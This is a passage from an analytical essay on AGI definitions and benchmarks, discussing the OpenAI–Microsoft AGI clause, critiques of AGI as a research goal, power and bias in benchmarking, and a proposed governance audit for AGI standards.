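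Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. This is the natural reading for the payments and the exclusive licence, but the announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. Aguilera Briones points out that the public terms don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has a role.

If Greg Brockman had formally declared AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, his declaration would have gone to the panel under the October terms, and the revenue sharing might have ended. The payments would not have changed under the April terms.

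### AGI as the goal of a whole field

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
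- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat political or ethical choices as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the examples.
- **Goal lottery.** A goal wins through luck or incentives rather than merit.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.
- **Normalised exclusion.** The people and disciplines with relevant knowledge have no say in the goals.

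Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give good evidence that these traps exist. For decades, researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Image-recognition software from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem remained more than eight years after the first reports in 2015. But neither case depended on anyone aiming for AGI. To show that this goal makes the traps worse, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without it. Instead of making that comparison, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a single goal covering everything attracts money and discourages people from asking what any particular system is for.

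Their examples from AGI are more relevant. They call the $100 billion threshold a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition. The Decoder's account makes the threshold look more like an addition to that definition, but someone who had read only the charter would not have known about it. They also argue that Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he hoped would encourage a wider range of research, have become one more contest for high scores, with extra publicity. They doubt that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but do not measure either.

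"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals and approaches at once, and including more communities and disciplines when choosing goals. For instance, computing power could go to a wider range of projects.

They also consider the opposing view that researchers should keep AGI and define it better. They accept that Morris and colleagues reduce the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. A standard that names the risks it addresses could also make its values visible. But they reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

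If the field must have an overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, so it fits poorly with their advice to be specific. They answer that established methods can test whether a technology meets people's needs, but those methods can be applied only after somebody has specified the people and the needs.

Their objections are to AGI as a goal, and a researcher could drop the goal and keep the measure. But the two would stay separate only if laboratories were not rewarded for raising their scores, and the history of benchmarks suggests that this would be difficult.

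### Who gains from benchmarks

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with how benchmarks distribute power. They find in AI benchmarking four of the five forms of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished. Exploitation occurs when researchers everywhere work to improve shared scores, but it is mainly rich companies that can turn the improvements into products. Marginalisation affects researchers who can't afford to compete or who work on less widely used languages. Powerlessness affects users who have to take the scores on trust and workers who label data to a client's instructions. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's standards are treated as everyone's.

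Some of the evidence is solid. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several over-represented men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. Collecting text from elsewhere costs money, and developers have little reason to pay for it if it doesn't improve their benchmark scores. There is also evidence of manipulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

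These findings show that benchmarks can be skewed and that companies sometimes abuse them, but not how much labour or money benchmarks transfer from weak institutions to strong ones. An unknown laboratory can also use public tests to show that its model beats a famous one. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that benchmarks are open in principle, but reply that few laboratories have the computing power to compete or the customers to profit from a lead.

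Whether this amounts to oppression depends on Young's theory as well as the facts. Branford and Kraft think most researchers mean well, and they don't claim that anyone designed the system to do harm. They call the injustice "avoidable" because powerful companies could change the system and haven't. A reader could accept everything they report about the datasets and still think "unfair competition" is a better description than "oppression".

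Omissions matter more in an AGI standard than in a narrower benchmark because the standard is meant to measure general ability. People can see that a translation benchmark without Quechua tests only other languages. But if an AGI standard omits Quechua, a system may count as generally intelligent without understanding the language, and developers won't improve its score by teaching it Quechua.

### The case for keeping a shared measure

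Without shared tests, each company could choose its own and announce that it had achieved AGI. AGI Society could compare GPT-6 Astra with earlier proposals only because researchers had written those proposals down before the model existed. Without AGI measures, laboratories would still pursue sales, users and investment, and outsiders can examine a published scoring rule more easily than a company's sales plan. A fair assessment would therefore compare research guided by a standard with research guided by whatever would replace it.

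Governments have a further reason to want shared definitions. Aguilera Briones sets out the argument that common thresholds let audits and legal protections work across borders, make countries' progress comparable, and save small states the expense of writing their own standards. He accepts these benefits and objects only to a country adopting a definition that nobody there can question.

Most of these arguments support shared tests more than a single total score or the name "AGI", since lawmakers can specify particular abilities instead. But a government that watches only the abilities on its list may miss a system improving at almost everything, including things nobody thought to list. A broad measure is useful for noticing such a change, even if officials then need narrower tests to decide how to respond.

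### Changing who decides

Using several standards side by side would make it harder for one formula to determine the whole field's goals. ARC Prize does this on a small scale with its two harnesses. But if companies can choose which results to publish, each will quote the standard on which it leads, so an independent body should publish all the results. The standards also have to differ in what they leave out, because even ten tests of coding and office work would give a laboratory no reason to improve a robot's grip.

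Participation can change what the standards include if participants have real influence. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Critics whom Branford and Kraft cite object to calling this democratic, because companies use the votes to improve their own products and voters have nowhere to discuss or reject the terms of the comparison. A stronger process would let the people affected change the tasks or the weights, or rule out certain uses of the score. Branford and Kraft favour repeated local evaluations of particular uses. These would suit a hospital or a school, but if every place chose its own test, nobody could compare their results.

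Aguilera Briones proposes a governance audit that anyone can apply to a definition before adopting it. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. He gives no score, because a technically excellent definition can still be under the control of an interested party. Applied to the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, the audit looks like this:

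| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | The two companies, following OpenAI's charter | The two companies | Not mentioned |
| What depended on the verdict? | Microsoft's commercial rights | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research access | None of the announced payments or licence terms |
| Who declared AGI? | OpenAI, according to public reports | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
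| Who checked the declaration? | No independent panel | An expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Who could change the terms? | The two companies | The two companies | The two companies |

The panel added an outside check, which addressed one weakness, but the companies could still change the terms between themselves, and they did so six months later. The audit also depends on disclosure. The public learnt of the $100 billion threshold only through a news report about documents OpenAI had given investors, so no outsider could have filled in the first column when the companies signed the 2023 agreement.

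Revising a standard causes difficulties even when the standard is run openly. Aguilera Briones praises the ARC puzzles' developers for publishing numbered versions and explaining their changes, though he notes they still control the design of the tasks. But ARC-AGI-2 was much harder than the first edition, so people could not directly compare scores on the two. Frequent revision makes a standard a poor record of progress, but without any revision its original omissions remain. Aguilera Briones recommends setting the rules before testing and never applying a change to results that are already known.

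The audit is largely untested, and Aguilera Briones discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his approach. Neither this interest nor OpenAI's interest in its charter makes a definition wrong.

The audit may be most useful to countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones cites an index covering 19 Latin American countries, which produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. Few could afford to develop a complete AGI standard. They could still adopt a foreign one and keep the right to dispute it, refuse particular revisions, or join the committee that writes it. Giving the decision to a domestic ministry would not be enough if it served a national AI company, so he would ask the same questions about the ministry as about the foreign laboratory.
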